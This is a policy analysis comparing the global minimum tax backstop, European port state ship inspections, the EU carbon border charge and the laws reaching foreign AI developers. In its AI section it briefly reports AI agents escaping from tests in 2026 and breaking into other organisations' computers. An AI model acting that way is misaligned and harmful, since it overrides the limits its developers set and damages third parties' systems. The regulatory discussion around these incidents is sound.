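Milin and Georges show why this matters with a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 in tax in one and nothing in the other. Under the Model Rules, the company owes another $15 for the second country, ignoring the substance carve-out. The US system adds its foreign profits together. At a minimum rate of 15%, the company would need to pay $30 on $200, so it would owe only $10 more. If the first country charged $30, the company would owe nothing more, even though it had paid no tax in the second.

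A US company with heavily taxed profit in Germany can therefore still gain by keeping other profit in a haven. The US rate on foreign profit is slightly lower than in the example, at 12.6–14% according to Milin and Georges. The United States can pass the test anyway because many of its companies' foreign profits are taxed more heavily abroad, including through the new domestic top-up taxes. So the US system looks adequate partly because other countries adopted the minimum tax.

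Milin and Georges doubt that the US tax system is adequate, especially after the new corporate tax breaks of 2025, and are concerned that the Treasury is weakening the alternative minimum tax through regulation. Mayer Brown reports that the Treasury has said its planned changes should not affect the exemption.

If the United States materially changes its tax system, for example by cutting its corporate rate, it must notify the other members within three months. They will then "consider the best path forward", in the OECD's words. No automatic mechanism like the switch-off in the Model Rules would bring US groups back under the IIR and UTPR.

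#### Which taxes the groups still owe

A US group that claims the exemption counts its top-up tax as zero under the IIR and UTPR worldwide. Suppose the parent in the earlier example is American and L has no domestic top-up tax. For 2025, M and N could divide the €60 million between them. From 2026 they can collect none of it, and only the US tax on foreign profit applies.

The exemption also covers holding companies in the middle of a group. If the American parent owned the L company through a Dutch holding company, the Netherlands could previously have charged the holding company the €60 million under its IIR, but it no longer can. A German group that owns foreign subsidiaries through an American holding company gets no exemption, because its ultimate parent is in Germany.

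The package's narrower safe harbour, which covers only headquarters profit, is harder to qualify for than the temporary one it replaces. A state still needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20%, but it must now also have a minimum tax and show that its large groups are unlikely to pay less than 15% tax at home. No state had qualified when the package appeared.

| Group's headquarters state | Foreign domestic top-up taxes | IIR | UTPR on headquarters profit | UTPR on other profit |
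|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised for domestic and foreign profit, like the United States | Owed | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Recognised for domestic profit only | Owed | Can apply | Zero | Can apply |
| Not recognised | Owed | Can apply | Can apply | Can apply |

The first column is the same in every row because the other governments won a concession in return. Low-tax states can still charge US groups a domestic top-up tax without reducing it for the tax those groups owe in the United States.

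Low-tax states also have a new reason to charge US groups a domestic top-up tax, because under the 2026 package the tax loses its qualified status if it exempts them. Cui had thought that such a selective tax would suit low-tax states best.

Suppose an American group and a German group each owe L €60 million in tax. If L exempts the American group, its tax stops qualifying, and Germany can tax the German group on the same profit without the usual credit for what it paid L. L would then be driving away German investors to please American ones. L could instead repeal the tax for both groups, but it would give up €120 million to attract American companies, and Germany would collect €60 million of that from the German group.

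For most low-tax states, this is a good reason to keep the tax. The reason is weaker for a state that hosts almost only US groups, because it has little to lose from other countries' IIRs. Even there, the US tax on foreign profit might take back part of what the companies saved.

Moving a headquarters has also become more attractive again, this time to the United States. Mayer Brown mentions that foreign groups may add a US parent company at the top to qualify for the exemption. They would escape the country-by-country test but come under the US tax on foreign profits, and they would still owe every domestic top-up tax. The gain is probably too small to justify the move for most groups, but it might be worthwhile for a company with a lot of profit in places without a domestic top-up tax.

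#### The review due by 2029

Governments promised to review the arrangement by 2029. They will look at how many states have domestic top-up taxes, whether some groups have gained an unfair advantage, and whether companies have moved their headquarters or shifted more profit to low-tax states that have no such tax. They have committed to "take action" on any substantial risk, but have not said what action.

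The reviewers may have little data. Returns for 2026 are not due until spring 2028, so the review will have only one or perhaps two years of returns. A US group that uses the exemption also has to provide detailed figures only to states with a domestic top-up tax. Its return will therefore contain very little about profit in low-tax states without one, which is the profit the reviewers have to examine. Older country-by-country tax reports may provide some of the missing information.

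### National laws and other applicants

Each state has to write the exemption into its own law. The OECD expects states that do so late to backdate it to the start of 2026, unless their constitution forbids this. A state that has not yet adopted the exemption may collect only its usual share of the UTPR, so it gains little by delaying. If M has adopted the exemption and N has not, N can still charge a US group €22.5 million but cannot take M's €37.5 million as well.

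EU member states can amend the minimum tax directive only unanimously. The European Commission avoided a vote by telling them, in a notice of 12 January 2026, that they could apply the new safe harbours under Article 32 of the existing directive. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* leaves open whether the notice is legally sufficient. The new treatment of tax incentives is especially hard to fit under Article 32, because it may reduce a group's top-up tax without bringing it to zero.

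In September 2026 the Dutch government sent parliament a bill to add the package's safe harbours to its minimum tax law. The bill, Tweede Kamer's *Wet veiligehavenregels Wet minimumbelasting 2024* (2026), includes the simplified calculation and the protection for tax incentives. Britain said soon after the agreement that it would adopt parts of the package. Until every relevant country has acted, US groups may have to set money aside in their accounts for taxes they will probably never pay.

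Other states can apply for the same exemption in 2027 or 2028. So far the United States is the only one on the OECD's list, but Wolters Kluwer thinks that China, India and Brazil may well apply too. China has a particular reason to seek at least the narrower safe harbour, because the temporary protection it qualified for with its 25% corporate tax rate has expired. The permanent version requires a domestic top-up tax or a similar minimum tax, and China has not adopted a domestic top-up tax.

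Such requests will be hard to judge. The OECD says it will assess later applicants on the same basis as the United States, but also that it will take into account that the ordinary minimum tax should remain the "primary system". If members apply the tests generously, more headquarters states will obtain exemptions from the IIR and UTPR for their groups, but if they are strict, applicants can reasonably complain that the United States had the tests written around its own laws.

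### Surrender or compromise

Critics of the package say governments abandoned the backstop as soon as a powerful state objected. According to RegFollower's summary, they argue that the package exempts powerful multinationals, will cost other countries billions in revenue, and will shift the momentum for tax reform from the OECD to the United Nations. Wolters Kluwer is more measured, but also finds that the exemptions have materially weakened the premise of the UTPR and that states now have a less compelling reason to adopt a domestic top-up tax.

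Supporters of the agreement emphasise what it preserves of the minimum tax. Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, called it "a landmark decision in international tax co-operation" and said it protected countries' tax bases. The Irish government's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) presented it as a way to preserve the aims of the minimum tax while letting the tax coexist with the US system.

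The US Treasury described the same deal differently, announcing that US-headquartered companies would remain subject only to US global minimum taxes, according to MSCI's *OECD Reaches Agreement On Global Minimum Tax Arrangement* (2026). The statement is true of taxes on a group's worldwide profit, but not of domestic top-up taxes.

Milin and Georges take a position between the two camps. They call the package a "regrettable and unnecessary setback" but prefer it to the likely alternatives, the collapse of the minimum tax or a round of American tax and trade reprisals. They would have preferred Congress to bring US law up to the OECD standard. They also think the new safe harbour for tax incentives weakens the minimum tax for everyone and will mostly help rich countries with high wages and many factories.

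The critics are right about the UTPR. It was mainly meant to deal with a large headquarters state that refused to apply the minimum tax, and groups from the largest such state are now exempt. The governments that had promised to collect the tax as a backstop backed down before they had seriously tried. The rule can still be used against companies from countries with less power to retaliate.

But the critics' broader claim that the minimum tax is now ineffective does not follow. Low-tax states were always likely to collect most of the money through their own top-up taxes, and the package keeps those taxes while making it costly to favour US groups. For US companies, the floor now depends mainly on whether low-tax states want the revenue and need to keep their taxes qualified, because there is much less threat that another country will collect the tax instead. The early signs are reasonably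 good, since Guernsey raised its revenue forecast eight months after the exemption.

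## Backup enforcement outside tax: ship inspections and the EU carbon border charge

Governments have hardly used the tax backstop, so there is little experience to judge it by. They have far more experience with ship inspections. European countries have inspected foreign ships in their ports under a common system since 1982, because some countries that register ships do little to enforce the rules on them. In a newer case, the EU has since January 2026 put a charge on imports for carbon emissions that the producing country did not price.

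### Inspecting other countries' ships

A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, its flag state. International conventions make the flag state responsible for ensuring that the ship is sound and its crew is trained and decently treated. But an owner in Greece can register a ship in Panama or Liberia, and registries earn fees from the ships they attract. A flag state can therefore compete for ships by inspecting them less, much as a low-tax state competes for profit.

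Other countries can respond through port state control. Their officials board a foreign ship in port, check it against the conventions, and can keep it there until the owner fixes what is wrong. The Paris MoU (2026), the agreement that coordinates these inspections in Europe and Canada, calls this a means of enforcement when the owner and the flag state have failed in their responsibility.

The agreement followed the wreck of the supertanker Amoco Cadiz off Brittany in 1978. According to IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, public anger pushed European governments to cover safety, pollution and working conditions together, and fourteen of them signed in January 1982. It now has 27 members, with Russia suspended since 2022. Joining is voluntary, but Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* says a country must first ratify the relevant conventions and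 have enough trained inspectors. According to a Council of the EU text, the EU later made the system a legal duty for its own members through a 2009 directive.

#### Ships from countries that stay out

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so a flag state could refuse to join a safety convention and offer shipowners a way around it. The "no more favourable treatment" clause largely removes that advantage. In the 1996 version of the Paris agreement, members promise to treat ships from countries outside a convention no better than ships from countries inside it (Officiële bekendmakingen, 1996).

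RISK4SEA's *Ships of Non-Parties* lists the same clause in the conventions on safety at sea, load lines, pollution, crew training, hull coatings and ballast water. The IOMOU, the equivalent agreement for the Indian Ocean, has it too.

The clause applies without the flag state's consent because the port state is regulating ships in its own port. The port state can enforce a convention once it has joined and the convention is in force. If a flag state stays out, its shipowners can even be worse off, because their ships have no convention certificates to show and inspectors have to judge the condition of the ship and the competence of the crew more directly.

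#### Choosing which ships to inspect

Ports cannot inspect every ship on every visit, so the Paris members give each ship a risk profile based on factors such as its type, age, flag and past inspections. The profile determines how soon the next inspection is due and how thorough it should be. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months, and low-risk ships much less often. Members must inspect every visiting ship in the most urgent category.

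A working paper from the Council of the EU describes a "fair share" system that assigns each country a number of inspections to carry out every year. The system resembles the UTPR formula for dividing top-up tax, except that it divides a burden rather than revenue. Without assigned shares, a port could leave inspections to its neighbours and attract the shipowners who most wanted to avoid them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)271* (2023) lists an uneven spread of inspections across EU ports among the problems to fix.

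If inspectors find a serious fault, they detain the ship. Members can ban a ship from all their ports if they have detained it repeatedly, or if it leaves detention without doing the agreed repairs. In the second case, under Paris MoU guidance, the country that detained the ship decides whether to ban it. That country may consult the flag state first, but it does not need permission. It then notifies the flag state, the other members, the bodies that run similar agreements elsewhere and the US Coast Guard.

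Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found faults in 9,879 of them, according to *Port State Control* (2026). They detained ships in 688 inspections (4.18%) and banned 19 ships. The most common faults involved fire safety, but inspectors also check things that are not visible on the ship itself, such as crew pay and contracts. In a late 2024 campaign on pay and contracts, they detained 30 of 3,863 ships for at least one such fault.

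#### Published lists of flags

Every year the Paris members sort flag states into a White, a Grey and a Black List. They count inspections and detentions over three years and leave out flags with fewer than 30 inspections. The calculation starts from a detention rate of 7% and allows a margin for chance:

Limits = 7% × inspections ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(inspections × 7% × 93%))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the Black List, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the White List. Panama had 5,731 inspections, so its limits were about 369 and 433, and its 338 detentions put it on the White List. Sierra Leone had a slightly lower detention rate, 5.8% against Panama's 5.9%, but remained on the Grey List because 172 inspections were too few to rule out luck.

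In mid-2026, the Paris MoU (2026) listed 40 flags as white, 19 as grey and 10 as black. Ships flying the black-listed flags accounted for about 5% of inspections and 20% of detentions between 2023 and 2025. Inspectors detained ships flying Cameroon's flag in 32% of inspections, compared with about 1% for Denmark and Norway.

A flag's place on the lists affects the risk profile of every ship that flies it. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is white-listed and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. A good registry can therefore offer owners fewer inspections and less time lost in port, which gives a flag state a commercial reason to enforce the rules.

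Some registries clearly care about their Paris MoU rating. Panama removed poor ships from its register and returned to the White List in July 2026 after several years on the Grey List, as The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”* reported. Sierra Leone's registry has publicised its best result so far, according to Ship Management International's *Sierra Leone Flag moves closer to Paris MoU White List*.

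It is less clear that owners choose flags based on the lists. Panama still has the largest registry by number of ships, even after its years on the Grey List. An owner with an old ship that seldom visits Europe may prefer a black-listed flag if it is cheap.

#### Whether ships are safer

*Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* presents a falling casualty rate, and its strong correlation with the detention rate, as proof that inspections have helped to eliminate substandard ships. The claim comes from the body that runs the inspections, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris agreement. Inspections may well have helped, but newer ships or better equipment could lower both rates even without inspections.

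Detention rates are a poor measure of safety. The Paris rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and the members found no single type of fault behind the increase. In the Asia-Pacific region, the rate fell while inspections reached a record 35,546, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. The US rate fell to 0.85% of 8,999 safety examinations, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026). These differences could reflect which ships visit each region, how officials choose ships to inspect, or how strict the inspectors are.

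The system also misses ships that stay away from port, and the Paris members warn that substandard ships are passing along their coasts without stopping. They also report a rise in false flags and forged certificates, which can hide who is responsible for a ship.

### Charging for carbon at the border

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) deals with a problem closer to tax competition. Under the EU's emissions trading system, power stations and heavy industry must hand over an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A steelmaker could avoid that cost by producing abroad, or lose customers to foreign rivals that don't pay it. Since the start of 2026, importers have had to account for the same cost. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) lists the goods covered as steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen.

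Importers pay by buying certificates, one for each tonne of emissions that remains after deductions. The certificate price is the average price at EU allowance auctions, calculated quarterly for 2026 and weekly from 2027. *CBAM Certificates*, a page from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, gives prices of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second. Certificates do not go on sale until 1 February 2027, as Silva reported in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (2026), so importers have not yet paid what they owe for 2026.

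Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) explains how importers calculate the charge. They start with the emissions from making the goods, then make deductions for the free allowances that EU producers receive and for any carbon price paid abroad.

Suppose making a shipment of steel emitted 2,000 tonnes of CO2, and the adjustment for free allowances removes 1,200 of them. At €75 a certificate, the importer owes €60,000 for the other 800 tonnes. If the steelmaker paid a carbon price of €15,000 on the shipment at home, the importer needs 200 fewer certificates and owes €45,000.

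| Carbon price paid at home | Refunded at home | EU charge | Total cost after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| €15,000 | €0 | €45,000 | €60,000 |
| €60,000 | €0 | €0 | €60,000 |
| €60,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 |

The exporting country can collect up to €60,000 on this shipment without making the steel more expensive in Europe. This puts it in much the same position as a low-tax state that can introduce a domestic top-up tax.

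The last row of the table shows that the carbon rules treat compensation much more strictly than the minimum tax treats grants. Under the regulation the European Commission issued in November 2026, importers must subtract free allowances, exemptions, refunds and other compensation from the foreign carbon price, as Haas explains in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (2026).

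#### Whether exporting countries have responded

The European Commission counts about 80 carbon taxes and trading systems in 95 jurisdictions, covering about 28% of global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. The border charge cannot explain most of these. South Korea started its trading system in 2015 and China started its national one in 2021, both before the EU enacted the charge in 2023.

Turkey and India are better candidates because they built their trading systems after the EU proposed the charge. Turkey also has a lot at stake because it is the EU's second-largest supplier of the covered goods by weight (Oral, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*, 2026). But the timing alone does not prove that the charge caused either country to act, since governments have other reasons to price carbon. Governments also did not have the final rules for the deduction until November 2026, so any response to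 the details has barely begun.

The November rules recognise the systems in Turkey, China, India, South Korea, Britain and several other countries, but recognition may be worth little at first. Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026) reported that Chinese companies can count only allowances they have paid for. A low carbon price also earns only a modest deduction, as *European Commission publishes draft implementing rules on CBAM carbon price deductions* (2026) pointed out when the rules were still a draft.

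Another condition weakens the incentive. Haas reports that a foreign carbon price counts only if it applies to goods sold at home as well as to exports. Suppose the steelmaker in the example sells a tenth of its output to the EU and emits 20,000 tonnes in all. To collect €60,000 on the EU shipment, its government would need a carbon price of €30 a tonne. The steelmaker would then pay €600,000 instead of the €60,000 the EU would have taken, so its costs would rise by €540,000.

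A domestic top-up tax does not have this drawback when other states apply an IIR or a UTPR, because those rules cover all the group's excess profit in the low-tax state, wherever its customers are. Under the carbon charge, only countries whose producers sell a large share of their output to the EU have a strong reason to act. Other countries' producers can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

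The incentive would be stronger if more importing countries imposed a carbon border charge. Britain is introducing its own, but its illustrative rates for 2027 are much lower than the EU's, according to Silva in *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (2026).

#### Exemptions and gaps

Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland are exempt because they take part in the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it. This exemption is the carbon charge's closest equivalent to the full switch-off in the tax rules. The United States sought easier treatment, and the EU promised in a joint statement in August 2025 to work on further flexibility.

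Other exemptions depend on the size of the import or the type of goods. In 2025 the Council of the EU described a proposal to exempt most small businesses and individuals through a new threshold. In 2026 the debate was over whether the European Commission should be able to suspend the charge on particular goods. Member states supported that power in June but set a higher financial threshold for using it, Makuch reported in *Member countries back EU Commission's carbon border tax kill switch* (2026). The European Parliament resisted the suspension clause in September, according to Renewable Matter's *CBAM*. The two sides reached a provisional deal on 1 December that includes a conditional "emergency brake" for price spikes, Silva reported in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (2026).

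Some of the pressure came from buyers inside the EU. Agroinformacion's *Varapalo europeo* (2026) reported complaints that the deal leaves farmers without real protection against higher fertiliser prices. A country that charges for imports can face demands for exemptions even without threats from foreign governments, because its own buyers may bear much of the cost.

The charge could also shrink if the EU gives its own industry more free allowances, because importers get a matching deduction. The European Commission proposed changes to the trading system in July 2026, and the member of the European Parliament leading work on the law followed with a draft in September. Neder finds in *EU ETS amendments* (2026), a position paper for the campaign group Sandbag, that both would increase these allowances.

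The December deal would also close a gap that lets foreign manufacturers avoid the charge on steel by turning the steel into a product that is not on the list. From 2028 the charge would cover another 417 products, mostly industrial goods made largely of steel and aluminium. The annual value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The Council and Parliament still have to adopt the deal formally.

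### How the two systems compare with the tax

| | Minimum tax | Ship inspections | Carbon border charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The state where the profit arises, then a parent's state | The flag state | The country of production |
| What switches the backup off | A recognised tax in a state with an earlier claim | Nothing entirely, but a good record means fewer inspections | A carbon price paid abroad, euro for euro |
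| What the backup state gains | Revenue | Safer ships in its ports and waters | Revenue, and fairer competition for its own producers |
| What must enter its territory | Nothing new, but the group needs a company there | The ship | The goods |

In all three systems another state has the first chance to act, but only the tax needs a strict order among the states that act later, because several of them could otherwise tax the same profit. A shipment of steel normally enters one market, so the EU and Britain can each charge for their own imports without agreeing on who goes first. A ship visits many ports, but members of the Paris Memorandum can avoid needless repeat inspections by sharing a database.

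The switch-offs also require different kinds of trust. A state that switches off its UTPR relies on the peer review of other states' laws. Port officials can look at how often they have detained Panamanian ships, so they do not have to decide whether Panama's maritime law is adequate. The EU looks at the carbon price a foreign producer actually paid. The port and EU tests are harder to satisfy with an unenforced law, but they require a steady supply of evidence about individual ships or factories.

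Ship inspections are the best evidence that states will act as backup enforcers without earning revenue from it. Port states pay for inspectors and delay some of their own trade, yet the Paris system has lasted for more than forty years. They have a direct interest in inspecting ships, because an unsafe tanker can be wrecked on their coast. But each country also benefits from inspections in neighbouring ports, so it has an incentive to do too few of its own. The members responded by setting annual inspection quotas, and the EU made the duty binding on its member states.

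Port states have also had an easier political task. The flags with the worst records in the Paris region are Cameroon, Tanzania and Comoros, which have little power to retaliate. US-flagged ships were detained once in 139 inspections and Chinese-flagged ships five times in 294, so strict enforcement has very little effect on either country. The tax backstop, by contrast, had to work against the United States, and governments backed down. The long life of port state control is therefore weak evidence that a backup would survive a dispute with a major power.

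When a ship or product physically enters the backup state, that state has something to hold or charge, and entry may also let officials check whether the owner or producer has met the standard. An inspector can test a fire door on a ship in port and detain the ship if the door does not close. Officials can charge imported steel, but they cannot check its emissions by inspecting it, because a beam from a clean furnace looks the same as one from a dirty furnace and the emissions took place in another country.

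The EU handles this by giving producers a reason to supply the information. An importer can use a factory's actual emissions if the factory provides verified figures. Otherwise the EU applies default values, and the importer can deduct only a default carbon price, whatever the factory actually paid, according to Haas. The EU cannot force a foreign steelworks to provide these figures, but a steelworks that emits less than the default values has good reason to do so, because its European customers would then need fewer certificates.

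## What deployment-market states can already require of foreign AI developers

Officials can test a finished AI model for dangerous abilities, just as they can inspect the ship. But as with the steel beam, they cannot tell from the finished product everything about how it was made. Testing the model won't show them how well the developer guarded it during training, or what happened in tests that the developer never reported.

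Some states now require this information from developers that want to sell in their markets. The EU's law goes furthest. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine foreign developers and take their models off its market, although by early December it had done neither.

*Global AI Governance—Part 2*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, predicts that most states will have more success with local businesses that use AI than with the foreign companies that develop it. Local businesses are numerous and a state can punish them without help from abroad, while the leading developers are few, powerful and far away. The paper argues that states can influence these developers only by working together, mainly through technical standards, and gives the EU's law as an example.

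### How the EU reaches a developer abroad

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (current text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). General-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, can do many different tasks. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it there as part of its business, even for free.

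A Californian developer comes under the EU AI Act when it offers its model to customers in Germany, even if it has no office in Europe and did all its testing at home. This holds even if it offers the model only through its own chatbot. The Act's duties for general-purpose models normally do not apply if the developer sells the model only outside the EU or uses it only for internal work.

A state can use the tax backstop to tax profit that has no connection to that state. The AI Act is narrower in this respect because it applies model by model, so a developer can keep its most dangerous model out of Europe while selling an older one there.

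All providers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm
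- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model against theft and attack

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms in question, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

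A voluntary code of practice turns these short duties into detailed commitments. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that does not sign must convince the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

#### A representative in the EU

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose AI model on the market there (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative checks that the developer has drawn up its technical documents and met its other duties, and keeps the documents available to regulators for ten years (The Art of Service, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*).

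If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models don't have to appoint a representative unless the model presents systemic risk, according to the text published by DATUREX.

A representative gives regulators much less leverage over the developer than the tax rules get from a local subsidiary, which has its own income and property. The representative may be a small outside firm that works for several developers. It provides the AI Office with an address and a file of documents, but not with any test results the developer chose to leave out of that file.

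#### Powers and fines

The AI Office can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then tell the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It can also fine a provider for failing to answer an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

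The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. If it earned only €2 billion of that in the EU, the fine could equal 30% of its EU turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be €15 million.

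A large fine may be hard to collect from a developer with few assets in Europe, since the developer could refuse to pay and leave. The threat of a fine works best against companies that want to keep their European customers.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission says it prefers to check compliance through technical talks with developers, but may use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

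The EU amended the Act in July 2026, just before enforcement began. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. They also gave the AI Office more work and new investigatory powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Office now generally supervises both a company's model and the AI systems the company builds on it.

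### Whether the EU's duties cover testing

The most important legal dispute is over how far the AI Act applies before a model goes on sale. The Act does not cover researching, testing or developing a model before its release, nor does it cover models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Yet *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission said developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

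Both positions make sense for a model that the developer later sells in the EU. The sale triggers the duty to assess risks, and a proper assessment has to cover how the developer trained and protected the model. The Commission's position is much harder to defend for a model that never reaches the market, because the duties are never triggered.

The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude gained access to three organisations' computers, and Google reported a similar incident with its Gemini model in September.

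The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and it does not fit an accidental escape well. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how far the AI Office's powers extend to unreleased models. He pointed out that the Act is product legislation and that its main concepts concern products that enter the market.

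Taking a model off the market may also do little to prevent the next accident. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin observed that a company can say it has shut down that model and now uses another. Pandit wants regulators to specify what they can require during development, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

### South Korea, California and New York

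South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign AI company must appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough, for instance if it averages a million daily users there. If the representative breaks the law, the Korean authorities treat the foreign company as having broken it.

The Korean law also imposes safety duties on developers of systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations. They must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the government. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such weak penalties are unlikely to influence a company with a million daily users, though bad publicity might.

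In the United States, the states have acted while the federal government has not. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the state laws with the EU's as of June 2026. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risk and take steps to reduce it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 72 hours under the New York law.

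| Law | When it covers a developer based elsewhere | Local representative | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer places the model on the EU market | Required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Its conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users | Required for large companies | 30 million won |
| California's S.B. 53 | The definition of a developer contains no test of location | Not required | $1 million per violation |
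| New York's RAISE Act | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so its law mainly regulates local companies. California is in effect their home state, and it can require information about activities that are hard to regulate through sales. Large developers there must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, the area where the EU's powers are most doubtful.

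New York is closer to a deployment-market state. Its law, which applies from January 2027, covers a Californian developer because New Yorkers use its model. The law could cover a Chinese developer for the same reason, although the state might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American business beyond its website.

The American laws are narrower than the EU's. CSIS finds that they cover fewer models because their thresholds for computing power and revenue are higher. They also define catastrophe as roughly 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while the EU includes violations of fundamental rights and environmental damage. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes that requirement.

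State legislators have also hesitated to require outside checks. California and New York considered making developers hire independent evaluators but dropped the requirement before their bills became law. Illinois kept it in S.B. 315, which it approved in 2026.

#### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants to replace these state laws with a single, light national law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would override existing and future state rules.

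An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to override one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The administration will therefore need Democratic votes, and may have to accept stronger safety duties to get them.

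If the state laws cease to apply, little at federal level would replace them. According to CSIS, the administration briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. The order it issued in June 2026 made the review voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements with a federal centre that tests models before release, but no federal law requires them to take part.

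### What regulators have done

Italy was an early example of a deployment-market state acting against a foreign developer. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, on the grounds that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI, which then had no establishment in the EU, blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access about a month later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to having their data used in training.

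The case showed that one country with a medium-sized market could get an American developer to make changes quickly. But the changes were to a website and its terms, and were easy to make and check. Italy used privacy law and did not ask OpenAI to show that the model was safe.

The EU started more cautiously. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described them as a preliminary step before any formal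 investigation.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

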